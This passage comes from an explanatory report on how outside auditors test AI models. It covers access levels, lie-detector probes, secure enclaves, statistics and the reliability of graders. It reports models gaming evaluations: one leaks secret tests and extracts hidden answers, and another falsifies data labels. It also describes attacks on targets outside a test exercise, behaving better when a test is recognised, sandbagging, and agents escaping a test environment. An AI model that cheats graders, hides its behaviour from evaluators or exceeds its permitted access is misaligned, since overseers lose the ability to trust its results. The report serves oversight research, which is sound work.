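The good scores also depended on testing the probes on the kind of lie they were trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind and only 0.67 on new ones. In one new kind, a model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question from someone with harmful intentions. In another, a model chose a different answer under pressure from the one it gave in neutral conditions, and the probes for two models did no better than chance at detecting this. More training data usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest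 that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which is missing when a model lies for some other reason. A company could therefore truthfully report that its lie detector scores 0.99 and still have little protection against kinds of lie it has not thought of.

The study was limited to two tasks that used tiny models with five input features and a third that used benchmark conversations. It tested no access beyond activations, so it doesn't show the value of fine-tuning or training data. Better methods might achieve more with the same resources, so the figures are a minimum. Even so, it seems right in general that an auditor who can't get one resource should check whether another will do instead. Thousands of extra queries can make up for a missing resource in a fairness audit, but no number of yes-or-no answers would have exposed the substitutions.

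### What evaluators of frontier models ask for

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published by Apollo Research with the auditing institute AVERI, bases its case on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Deleting passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An auditor who could only query the model would have recorded the better behaviour without knowing that it partly depended on o3's suspicion that it was being tested.

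Apollo Research asks for the raw reasoning text and the ability to edit it. A summary might leave out the passage in which the model mentions being tested. Even the full text can be incomplete, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. In its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8 per cent and unwritten signs, visible only in the activations, at 6.5 per cent. Anthropic has also suppressed the internal signals connected with this awareness to see how a model behaves when it takes a test for real use. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do this too.

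It also asks for versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Training a model to refuse can suppress a dangerous tendency without removing it, and an auditor can look for that tendency in a version without the training. An auditor can also use this version to tell whether the model or a separate filter blocked an answer. Fine-tuning can also reveal these tendencies, since a small number of examples can undo much of a model's safety training. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model or someone might steal its weights.

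In July 2026 Apollo Research asked for outside auditors to have access to checkpoints, which are copies of a model that the developer saves during training. MINT's *Apollo Research wants outside auditors inside frontier training runs*, a research newsletter article, describes the proposal. Apollo Research worries that a model might begin to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it before outsiders see the finished version. The auditors would test the checkpoints, inspect the training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs.

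Checkpoints from the same training run can behave differently. In one scenario, a late checkpoint from an o3 run chose to satisfy the program grading its answers over its developers' wishes 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier checkpoint. It is plausible but unproven that bad behaviour can disappear from view as training continues, and this result doesn't support that idea because the later checkpoint behaved worse.

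Evaluators also need time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reported in January 2026 that no frontier company appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days, the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice. In the sandbagging game, the auditors ran out of time before they could fine-tune the second sandbagger on the test it was deliberately failing. A later analysis suggests that this fine-tuning would probably have exposed it.

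Apollo Research carries out evaluations of this kind, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its most persuasive proposal is to give outsiders access equivalent to what an AI company's own testers had, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. This avoids a long argument over what counts as "sufficient", because the company has already judged that access to be useful. But a company with shallow internal tests would have to give outsiders very little access.

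### Theft, trade secrets and privacy

Companies have serious reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out the dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank. With support from Google, they consulted 39 experts from companies, evaluation groups and elsewhere, and rated how much each type of access would help someone steal a model, work out how the company built it, tamper with it or get around its safeguards.

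Experts found some risk in every type of access. A rival who can only query the model can still train an imitation on its answers, as OpenAI suggested in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done. Someone who can read the weights can make an exact copy. Knowledge of the training data and methods helps a competitor build something similar. The experts gave the worst ratings overall to the ability to change the weights, because an intruder could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. These ratings are judgements, not measured rates of harm.

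In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Of the incidents in the report, this is the closest to an audit gone wrong. Most of the others did not involve evaluators. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater danger than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

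Auditor access also raises a privacy problem, because training data and logs can contain information about people who never agreed to let an auditor read it. Those people have no say in what the auditor and the company promise each other. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators request only what their task requires and that companies make it technically difficult to extract more.

The risk of theft is a strong reason not to send an auditor a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason not to let the auditor examine them where they are stored.

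### Ways to let an auditor in

The simplest arrangement is for the auditor to work in a secure room on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts can also penalise leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Hurel and colleagues add measures such as background checks, logs of each session, hardware security keys and passwords that expire when the audit ends. If the auditor needs to fine-tune the model, the company can provide a separate copy in an isolated environment, so that the changes don't affect the version customers use.

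Working on site doesn't guarantee an auditor useful access. For a report in August 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could examine only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. MINT reports that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, which is probably what an auditor assessing the next model would most want to know.

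Auditors can also work remotely through an interface that runs their analyses on the company's computers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model, then submits them to run on the real one. Such an interface is hard to design because someone who collects enough detailed results may be able to reconstruct some of the weights. The company therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone other than the company should settle any dispute.

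An ordinary interface still reveals the auditor's questions to the company, which could train its next model to answer them. In August 2026 AVERI and Google tried to protect both sides' secrets with a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. MINT's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* describes how they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model:

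1. Google and AVERI each approved the code that would run in the enclave. The hardware then produced a signed record of the code it was running, a process called attestation, so that neither side could secretly replace it.
2. Some of Google's code contained trade secrets. Google could hide those parts, and a separate program checked that hidden code used only approved functions, none of which could send AVERI's questions over the network.
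3. Google supplied its weights and AVERI its questions, both in encrypted form. The model answered the questions inside the enclave.
4. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers. It graded them and gave Google a confidential report.

The trial didn't fully achieve this design. Google could not convert all of its code into a form the checking program could handle, so AVERI agreed to accept some of it unchecked. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The test ran on a single processor, and nobody has shown that the design works for a model that needs many. Encryption should slow the computation by less than 5 per cent, but the legal agreements and code reviews took a lot of work. Neither side published a safety score.

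AVERI saw only the model's answers, which it could have obtained through an ordinary API. The advance was keeping the questions secret, which is valuable for tests that an evaluator wants to reuse and government tests whose questions are themselves dangerous. An enclave could in principle also run an approved analysis of activations and release only the result, which would meet most of the companies' objections to white-box audits. Until someone demonstrates this on a large model, working on site is the more practical way to examine a frontier model's internals.

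### The least access for each question

The table lists the minimum access an auditor is likely to need to answer some common audit questions. It assumes that the company has supplied the right model, which the auditor has to confirm separately.

| Audit question | Least access likely to answer it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does a score favour one group over another? | Black-box, with thousands of queries or real decisions | Small samples produce large errors |
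| Does the hospital score find the sickest patients? | Scores, together with the patients' health records | Explaining the fault also requires knowing what the label measured |
| Can an ordinary user get dangerous help from the public app? | Black-box access to the app with its current settings | The result doesn't cover rare failures or other versions |
| Did the model refuse, or did a filter block the answer? | A version with the filter switched off | The operator may change the filter later |
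| Could the model do something dangerous if it stopped refusing or underperforming? | Fine-tuning on correct examples of the task, using an isolated copy | The auditor needs a correct example, and improvement doesn't prove deception |
| Does the model behave better because it recognises a test? | Raw reasoning text that the auditor can edit; activations if the model doesn't write about the test | Suppressing the recognition may change other behaviour |
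| Is the model lying? | At least one hidden layer, with examples of the relevant kind of lie | Detectors often miss unfamiliar kinds of lie |
| Did the company substitute one answer for another? | Raw scores and hidden layers, including one near the input | Even then, detection is unreliable without enough data |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Unknown; start with raw text completion, then ask for weights and training data | Failing to find an objective is weak evidence that there is none |
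| Did bad behaviour appear during training and then go out of sight? | Earlier checkpoints, training data and records of what the developer changed | Few outsiders have had this access, so the methods are largely untested |

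## Testing the model and stating how sure the result is

Once the company has granted access, the auditor usually starts by stating the harm and how it would come about, then chooses tasks that represent it and gets the model to do its best at them. Next, the auditor adds controls, scores the answers, checks the scorer, and reruns some of the developer's own tests. The last step is to report how uncertain the result is. Mistakes in the early steps tend to be the worst, because statistical analysis can't correct for testing the wrong thing.

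### From a harm to a set of tasks

"Chemical weapons" is too broad a threat to test, so the auditor first writes down who would cause the harm, what resources they would have, and where the model would make a difference. For the invented chatbot, suppose the person is a student with little laboratory experience, and specialists say such people fail mostly because they can't work out what went wrong, rather than because they lack facts. The tasks should measure how much the chatbot helps with troubleshooting. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it started from three routes to catastrophe, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*: the model automates AI research, copies itself and escapes control, or sabotages the work people give it. Each route has to be tested with different tasks.

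Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives two examples of doubtful tests in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). A quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles.

A test that OpenAI ran in 2025 clearly scored some cases wrongly. It measured whether models keep to a system prompt when a user pushes against it, and a higher score was supposed to mean a safer model. In one case, the system prompt told the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend who seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. Every model gave plain first-aid advice instead of a poem, and the test marked them all as failing. OpenAI (2025) says these "failures" were really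 successes. Training a model to score perfectly on this test would have made it more dangerous.

The error can also make a model look better than it is. In the same exercise, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes resisted harmful requests that testers had translated into languages such as Guaraní, apparently because the models couldn't interpret them. That protection would disappear as soon as a later model could interpret the language. An auditor can catch both kinds of error by reading a few dozen passes and failures before the main run and asking specialists whether each mark reflects the property the claim describes.

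### Elicitation and controls

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. It matters for dangerous abilities because criminals may spend months on a task when the auditor has only an afternoon for it. The auditor therefore asks for a version of the model that doesn't refuse, gives it suitable tools and plenty of room to reason, and fine-tunes it if the company permits. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company gave cybersecurity and biology testers versions with and without safety measures, and let several organisations read the models' reasoning.

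The auditor should also report how many attempts the model had. A model that solves a task in 10 per cent of independent attempts will solve it at least once in 20 attempts about 88 per cent of the time. The second figure matters to a user who can recognise a correct answer.

Refusals make it harder to measure what a model can do. If a model solves 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, the share it is able to solve lies between 40 and 70 per cent. According to the LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some tests to get a cautious upper bound. This is sensible for ruling out a danger, but the commentary suggests that a few large jumps in the scores may have come from this adjustment. An auditor can avoid the confusion by publishing both ends of the range.

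An auditor testing for a tendency, such as whether a model sabotages its users, should make the situation as ordinary as possible and avoid coaxing the model into the behavior.

A control is a comparison run that differs from the main one in one way. For a weapons test, it might be a group of students who have a search engine but no chatbot. For a refusal test, it might be a set of harmless chemistry questions, because without them a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

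Apollo Research included control runs when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra put false labels on data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. It produced none in 20,000 control runs, in which the instructions also explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. If the false labels had been random errors, they should have appeared in about 34 control runs. Their absence suggests that Astra falsified the data on purpose, although the explanation might also have made it more careful.

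Changing one sentence in a model's instructions can greatly change how it behaves in a test. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Either result alone would have given a poor picture of the model's behavior.

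### Scoring the answers and checking the scorer

When there are thousands of answers to mark, auditors usually use another language model as the grader. Graders make mistakes that can favour one kind of model. In one of OpenAI's 2025 tests, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without saying so. The grader marked one Claude model's blunt refusal as safe but failed another model's answer, which listed lawful criteria that apply equally to every tenant. After reading many such cases, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on that test.

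False alarms do the most damage when real failures are rare:

observed rate = (true rate × share of failures caught) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose the true failure rate is 5 per cent, and the grader catches 90 per cent of failures but also flags 3 per cent of good answers. The observed failure rate is then 0.045 + 0.0285, or about 7.4 per cent, and nearly two in five of the flagged answers are good. An auditor can correct for this by having specialists mark a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers without seeing the grader's labels. The auditor can then use the grader's two error rates from that sample to solve for the true failure rate.

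Having the grader model judge the same answer again adds limited information, because a model that misreads an answer once will often misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore treats repeated verdicts on one answer as correlated, so ten of them count as fewer than ten independent verdicts.

### Rerunning the developer's tests

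Few auditors can repeat everything the developer did, so Frontier Model Forum suggests rerunning tests whose results are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Reruns can expose programming errors, biased scoring, and scores that change when someone slightly rewords a question. An error of this kind, in how OpenAI set up the original runs, led it to correct Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, nearly three weeks after release.

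When auditors repeat a test, they should compare the results question by question. Suppose an auditor reruns 200 of a developer's questions. The developer recorded 10 failures on these and the auditor finds 20. If the auditor compares only the totals, the difference falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. But suppose that 8 questions failed both times, 2 failed only for the developer and 12 failed only for the auditor. McNemar's test uses just the questions on which the two runs disagree:

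χ² = (|12 − 2| − 1)² ÷ (12 + 2) ≈ 5.8

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time, so the auditor has good reason to ask what the developer did differently. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also recommends pairing for comparisons between models. Pairing removes much of the noise from differences in question difficulty and requires no extra testing.

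Some tests are too expensive to rerun. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as it could make them. It asked outsiders to review the method and results rather than repeat the work, and says it changed the fine-tuning in response. Reviewers can find flaws in a test's design this way, but not bugs in the code that ran it.

### Error bars, and why repeats count for less

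Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 unrelated requests and it fails on 50, a rate of 5 per cent. Another 1,000 requests would give a slightly different rate. The standard error estimates how much the rate varies by chance:

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the failure rate and n is the number of independent answers. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the standard error:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0135, or about 1.4 percentage points

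The auditor can report a failure rate of 5 per cent, with a plausible range of 3.6 to 6.4 per cent. The formula doesn't work when there are no failures, but the auditor can then use the 3/n rule from the examination of training data.

Suppose the 1,000 answers come from 50 tasks, each repeated 20 times. Some tasks are much harder than others, so answers to the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks. When ρ is 0, answers to the same task are no more alike than answers to different tasks. When ρ is 1, every repeat of a task gives the same result, so the 19 extra answers to each task add no information.

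The statistician Leslie Kish worked out the correction in 1965 for surveys that interview several people in the same neighbourhood. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. With B answers per task:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

corrected margin = simple margin × √(design effect)

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7. Its square root is about 2.6, so the margin grows from 1.4 points to about 3.5, and the plausible range becomes 1.5 to 8.5 per cent. The 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 149 independent ones. If the company had promised a failure rate below 7 per cent, an auditor using the simple calculation would have confirmed the promise without enough evidence, because the correct range extends above 7 per cent.

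The same 1,000 answers give very different margins depending on how the auditor divides them up:

| Design, with a 5% failure rate and ρ = 0.3 | Design effect | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, 1 answer each | 1 | 1.4 |
| 500 tasks, 2 answers each | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 200 tasks, 5 answers each | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 50 tasks, 20 answers each | 6.7 | 3.5 |

With 50 tasks, even unlimited repeats would not bring the margin below about 3.3 points. The auditor should nearly always write more tasks before running more repeats. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, though one of their confidence interval formulas treats every repeat as independent. They measured correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on two tests of AI agents, so 0.3 is at the low end of what an auditor should expect.

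A symmetrical margin is also slightly misleading when there are few tasks and the failure rate is low. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives about 2.5 to 9.8 per cent for the 50-task example. The correction matters only if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about tasks outside the test. The margin for the failure rate on those 50 tasks alone would be about 1.1 points, but people rarely want to know that rate.

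Test results are less certain when answers are related, because each answer adds less new information. *Who Gets Named* (2026) took 20 answers per prompt, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, and calculated that its 2,400 answers held as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested advice on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions on each underlying rule. Accounting for this grouping widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points, and the differences between the best models were no longer statistically significant. On a popular reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large when the calculation accounted for the grouping.

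Readers can't make these corrections if the developer leaves out the basic numbers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), two Stanford researchers complained that the Astra system card didn't even give the number of questions in its internal test for made-up facts. An auditor should publish at least the number of tasks, the number of answers per task, the correlation and the margin.

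### GPT-5.6 Sol: a score that depended on the rules

A margin of error covers only chance, not disagreement about what should count as a success. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, that disagreement mattered far more than chance.

METR measures a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task at which it estimates the model would succeed half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says METR gives the model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5 scored about 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025.

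OpenAI gave METR good access to Sol, supplying both the final model and a version without its usual guardrails, along with the raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

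METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks needed to find a strong model's limit.

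Counting cheating as failure measures how much work Sol completes as instructed, while counting it as success measures how often Sol can get a passing mark by any means. An auditor concerned about dangerous abilities wants to know what Sol could do if it had to solve the tasks honestly. An attempt in which it cheated doesn't show that, since Sol may have cheated because it couldn't do the work or because cheating was quicker. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a tester who words them differently might get a different rate.

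METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement, which seems right. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, so the conclusion depends partly on the company's own figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that Sol did not reach even the lower "High" level, and METR's published conclusion doesn't settle whether that is true.

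Before the test, an auditor can write down what counts as cheating and how to score it. If the auditor finds a loophole, they can close it and rerun the affected tasks. If there is no time for that, they can publish the result under every reasonable scoring rule, as METR did, to at least show readers how much the result depends on the rule.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for tests of tendencies, since a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test can pass them all. Auditors have three main ways to measure it. They can search the model's written reasoning, usually with another language model, for remarks about being tested. They can look in the activations for signs of awareness that the model doesn't write down, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They can also check how realistic the test is by asking a judge to tell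 test conversations from real ones.

OpenAI used the first and third methods on Astra. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step of 54,218 programming tasks in a simulated workspace. OpenAI staff had originally given these tasks to earlier models. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. A judge shown a real and a simulated version of the same run picked the simulated one as real 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

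This is a fairly convincing design, because the tasks were real and the comparison doesn't rely on a perfect simulation. Apollo Research's tests used more artificial scenarios and found much more awareness of being tested. At one reasoning setting, Astra wrote about being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6 per cent. Apollo Research had only three days for the work. It said that, given this limit and Astra's awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

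OpenAI also tracks a broader category, metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI compares tests that prompt this reasoning to tests whose questions have leaked into the training data. One of its main pieces of evidence for Astra's good behaviour came from a honeypot, a forbidden shortcut planted in a hacking test. Sol took the shortcut most of the time, while Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on LessWrong, replies that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of these runs and could probably recognise the contrived set-up. This objection weakens OpenAI's evidence but doesn't show that Astra would have taken the shortcut in real use.

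A rough calculation gives an idea of what a clean result is worth. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model is well behaved, or that it misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. The auditor runs 300 tests and sees no misbehaviour. The result depends on how many of the tests the model recognised:

| Share of tests the model recognised | Chance that a bad model passes all 300 | Auditor's confidence that the model is well behaved |
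|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% |
| Half | 22% | 82% |
| 90% | 74% | 57% |
| All | 100% | 50%, as before the test |

The auditor never knows the true share, because the rate in the written reasoning is only a minimum. That rate may also be getting less reliable. When OpenAI told models to control the style or content of their reasoning, Astra did so in 60.9 per cent of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. A model that can control its reasoning when told to could in principle leave out its suspicions.

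Training against bad behaviour can make it harder to detect. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that training cut covert actions by the o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but warns that the models might also have become better at spotting tests. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. It said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra fits that description in some respects, but it would also fit if OpenAI's training had worked.

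Misbehaviour in a test is usually stronger evidence than good behaviour, but a model's awareness that it may be in a test can weaken both. Astra often considered that the UK institute's hacking exercise might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it rightly believes they are fake, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But the institute points out that other models have wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated and then taken unauthorised actions. An auditor should therefore treat a model's belief that it was being tested as at most a partial explanation for its misbehaviour.

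### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. Both companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards for these tests. They were third parties to the models they tested, but also direct competitors.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed system prompts as well as its own best models or slightly better. The Claude models were worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, although grader errors accounted for much of one gap. On tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. Anthropic found that o3 was the most robust of the OpenAI models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini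 were more willing to help with misuse, including with detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

OpenAI acknowledged that the comparisons were rough. In the test of system prompts, people had attacked particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed the most effective conversations word for word to Claude. Someone attacking Claude directly would probably have found other weaknesses, so Claude's good scores may be too high. One jailbreak test used 60 questions in about 20 variations each. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.3, those roughly 1,200 answers would provide only as much information as about 180 independent ones.

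As an audit, the exercise lacked a stated claim, a threshold and anyone who could insist on seeing more. Each company chose what to test, and the models were already on sale. The exercise was useful mainly because technically skilled outsiders tried unfamiliar scenarios and published unwelcome results about both companies' products, as well as faults in the tests. Competitors have little incentive to hide each other's faults, but they may share an interest in avoiding the most embarrassing questions.

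### Automated auditors

Human testers can read only a small fraction of what a model might say, so developers and government institutes increasingly use AI agents to test other models. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in 2025. A person writes a short description of a scenario, and the agent turns it into a long conversation. The agent plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the model tries to use, and can go back and try a different approach. A judging model then scores the transcripts so people can read the most worrying ones first. The UK institute used its own version of Petri to simulate the hacking exercises in which Astra attacked outside targets.

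The automated auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations of AuditBench's models with planted behaviours when it used ordinary chat. When Sheshadri and colleagues also gave it 50 Petri transcripts for each model, its success rate fell to 30.9 per cent. The transcripts helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. Successes rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs for a habit of giving in to users who were wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 for a hidden concern for animal welfare. With the transcripts, the auditor spent less time questioning the model and pursued ideas it had found in them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so scenarios written for the model being audited might have worked better.

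Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of investigations of the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent of the hardest. Nobody knows which group a frontier model with a real hidden behaviour would resemble, so relying on the higher figure would be unwise.

These rates are generous because the auditor needed only one correct guess out of ten to succeed. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so the rates don't show how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a model without any. The overt saboteurs in the study by Treutlein and colleagues were much easier to detect.

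Repeating an investigation helps less than the average success rate suggests, because the chance of success varies widely between behaviours. If each run had an independent 35.5 per cent chance of success, ten runs would find the hidden behaviour about 99 per cent of the time. But with ordinary chat, the auditor detected one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, compared with 15 of 16 with each of two other tools. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore switch tools before repeating the same investigation.

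Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an automated agent investigates and finds nothing. Even if the agent never raises false alarms, a detection rate of 35.5 per cent reduces the suspicion only to about 7 per cent. The best tool's average detection rate of 58 per cent would reduce it to between 4 and 5 per cent, and the detection rate for the hardest models would reduce it only to 8 per cent. Automated auditors are already good at finding behaviour that models show fairly openly, and are cheap enough to run on every release, but when they find nothing, that is rather weak evidence that a model is hiding nothing.

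## Confirming that the evidence is genuine

An auditor can design and score a test well and still reach a wrong conclusion because the evidence doesn't reflect the deployed system. The tested version may differ from the one customers use. The company may have selected or altered what the auditor saw. The records may also be inaccurate, as when a logging program silently drops failed requests, or as with the altered agent transcripts in the Hugging Face incident. More testing doesn't solve any of these problems, because more answers from the wrong model only give a more precise estimate of that model's behavior.

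### The wrong version: GPT-5.5 and Llama 4

Many differences between versions come from ordinary cost-saving measures. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several: a provider can switch to a smaller model at busy times, round the weights to fewer digits, cut the amount of earlier text the model takes into account, or reuse a stored reply to a similar question. If the provider does this only occasionally, customers can't detect it from the text they receive.

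A mismatch between the version an auditor receives and the version released can also be accidental. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to answer every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave the institute had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

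OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. This is useful evidence about known attacks, but it doesn't show how long a skilled team would need to find a new one. The institute had needed six hours to find one for the earlier safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, while accepting that the safeguards might be robust. That seems fair, because the institute's result applied to safeguards that OpenAI had since replaced, and nobody outside the company's own testing programme had confirmed that the new ones worked.

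The system card also discloses that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests for biological risks, examined two pre-release checkpoints that differed slightly from the deployed model. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the deployed model.

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced a score that put it second on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Meta had chosen to submit an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, rather than the model people could download. It mentioned this in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The released version later came 32nd. Both scores may have been accurate, but readers had good reason to take the first as a score for the released model. When a model's weights are public, the ranking's operators can avoid this confusion simply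 by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

### Fairwashing

Fairwashing is the presentation of a biased model as fair. The lender discussed earlier, whose model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, could publish a simplified set of rules that supposedly explains the model's decisions. The rules could approve 60 per cent of both groups while differing from the model on only 15 per cent of the second group, which is 7.5 per cent of all decisions if the groups are the same size. The lender could then truthfully say that its rules match the model 92.5 per cent of the time, and an auditor who examined only the rules would find no gap in approval rates.

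The lender could also recognise the auditor's queries and change some refusals to approvals. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot detect this without other information, because if the lender picks its answers to look fair, some fair model would have given exactly the same ones. Extra queries don't help, because the lender can alter those answers too. Goyal and colleagues met this limit in practice when they could not use their probes to distinguish substituted yes-or-no answers from honest ones.

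An auditor can detect false answers if they know that the model is simple. Suppose a lender says that it approves everyone above a set income threshold. If it approves an applicant on £35,000 and refuses one on £40,000, either one of those answers or the lender's description is false. A large neural network can fit almost any pattern of answers, so the auditor can't expose false ones this way.

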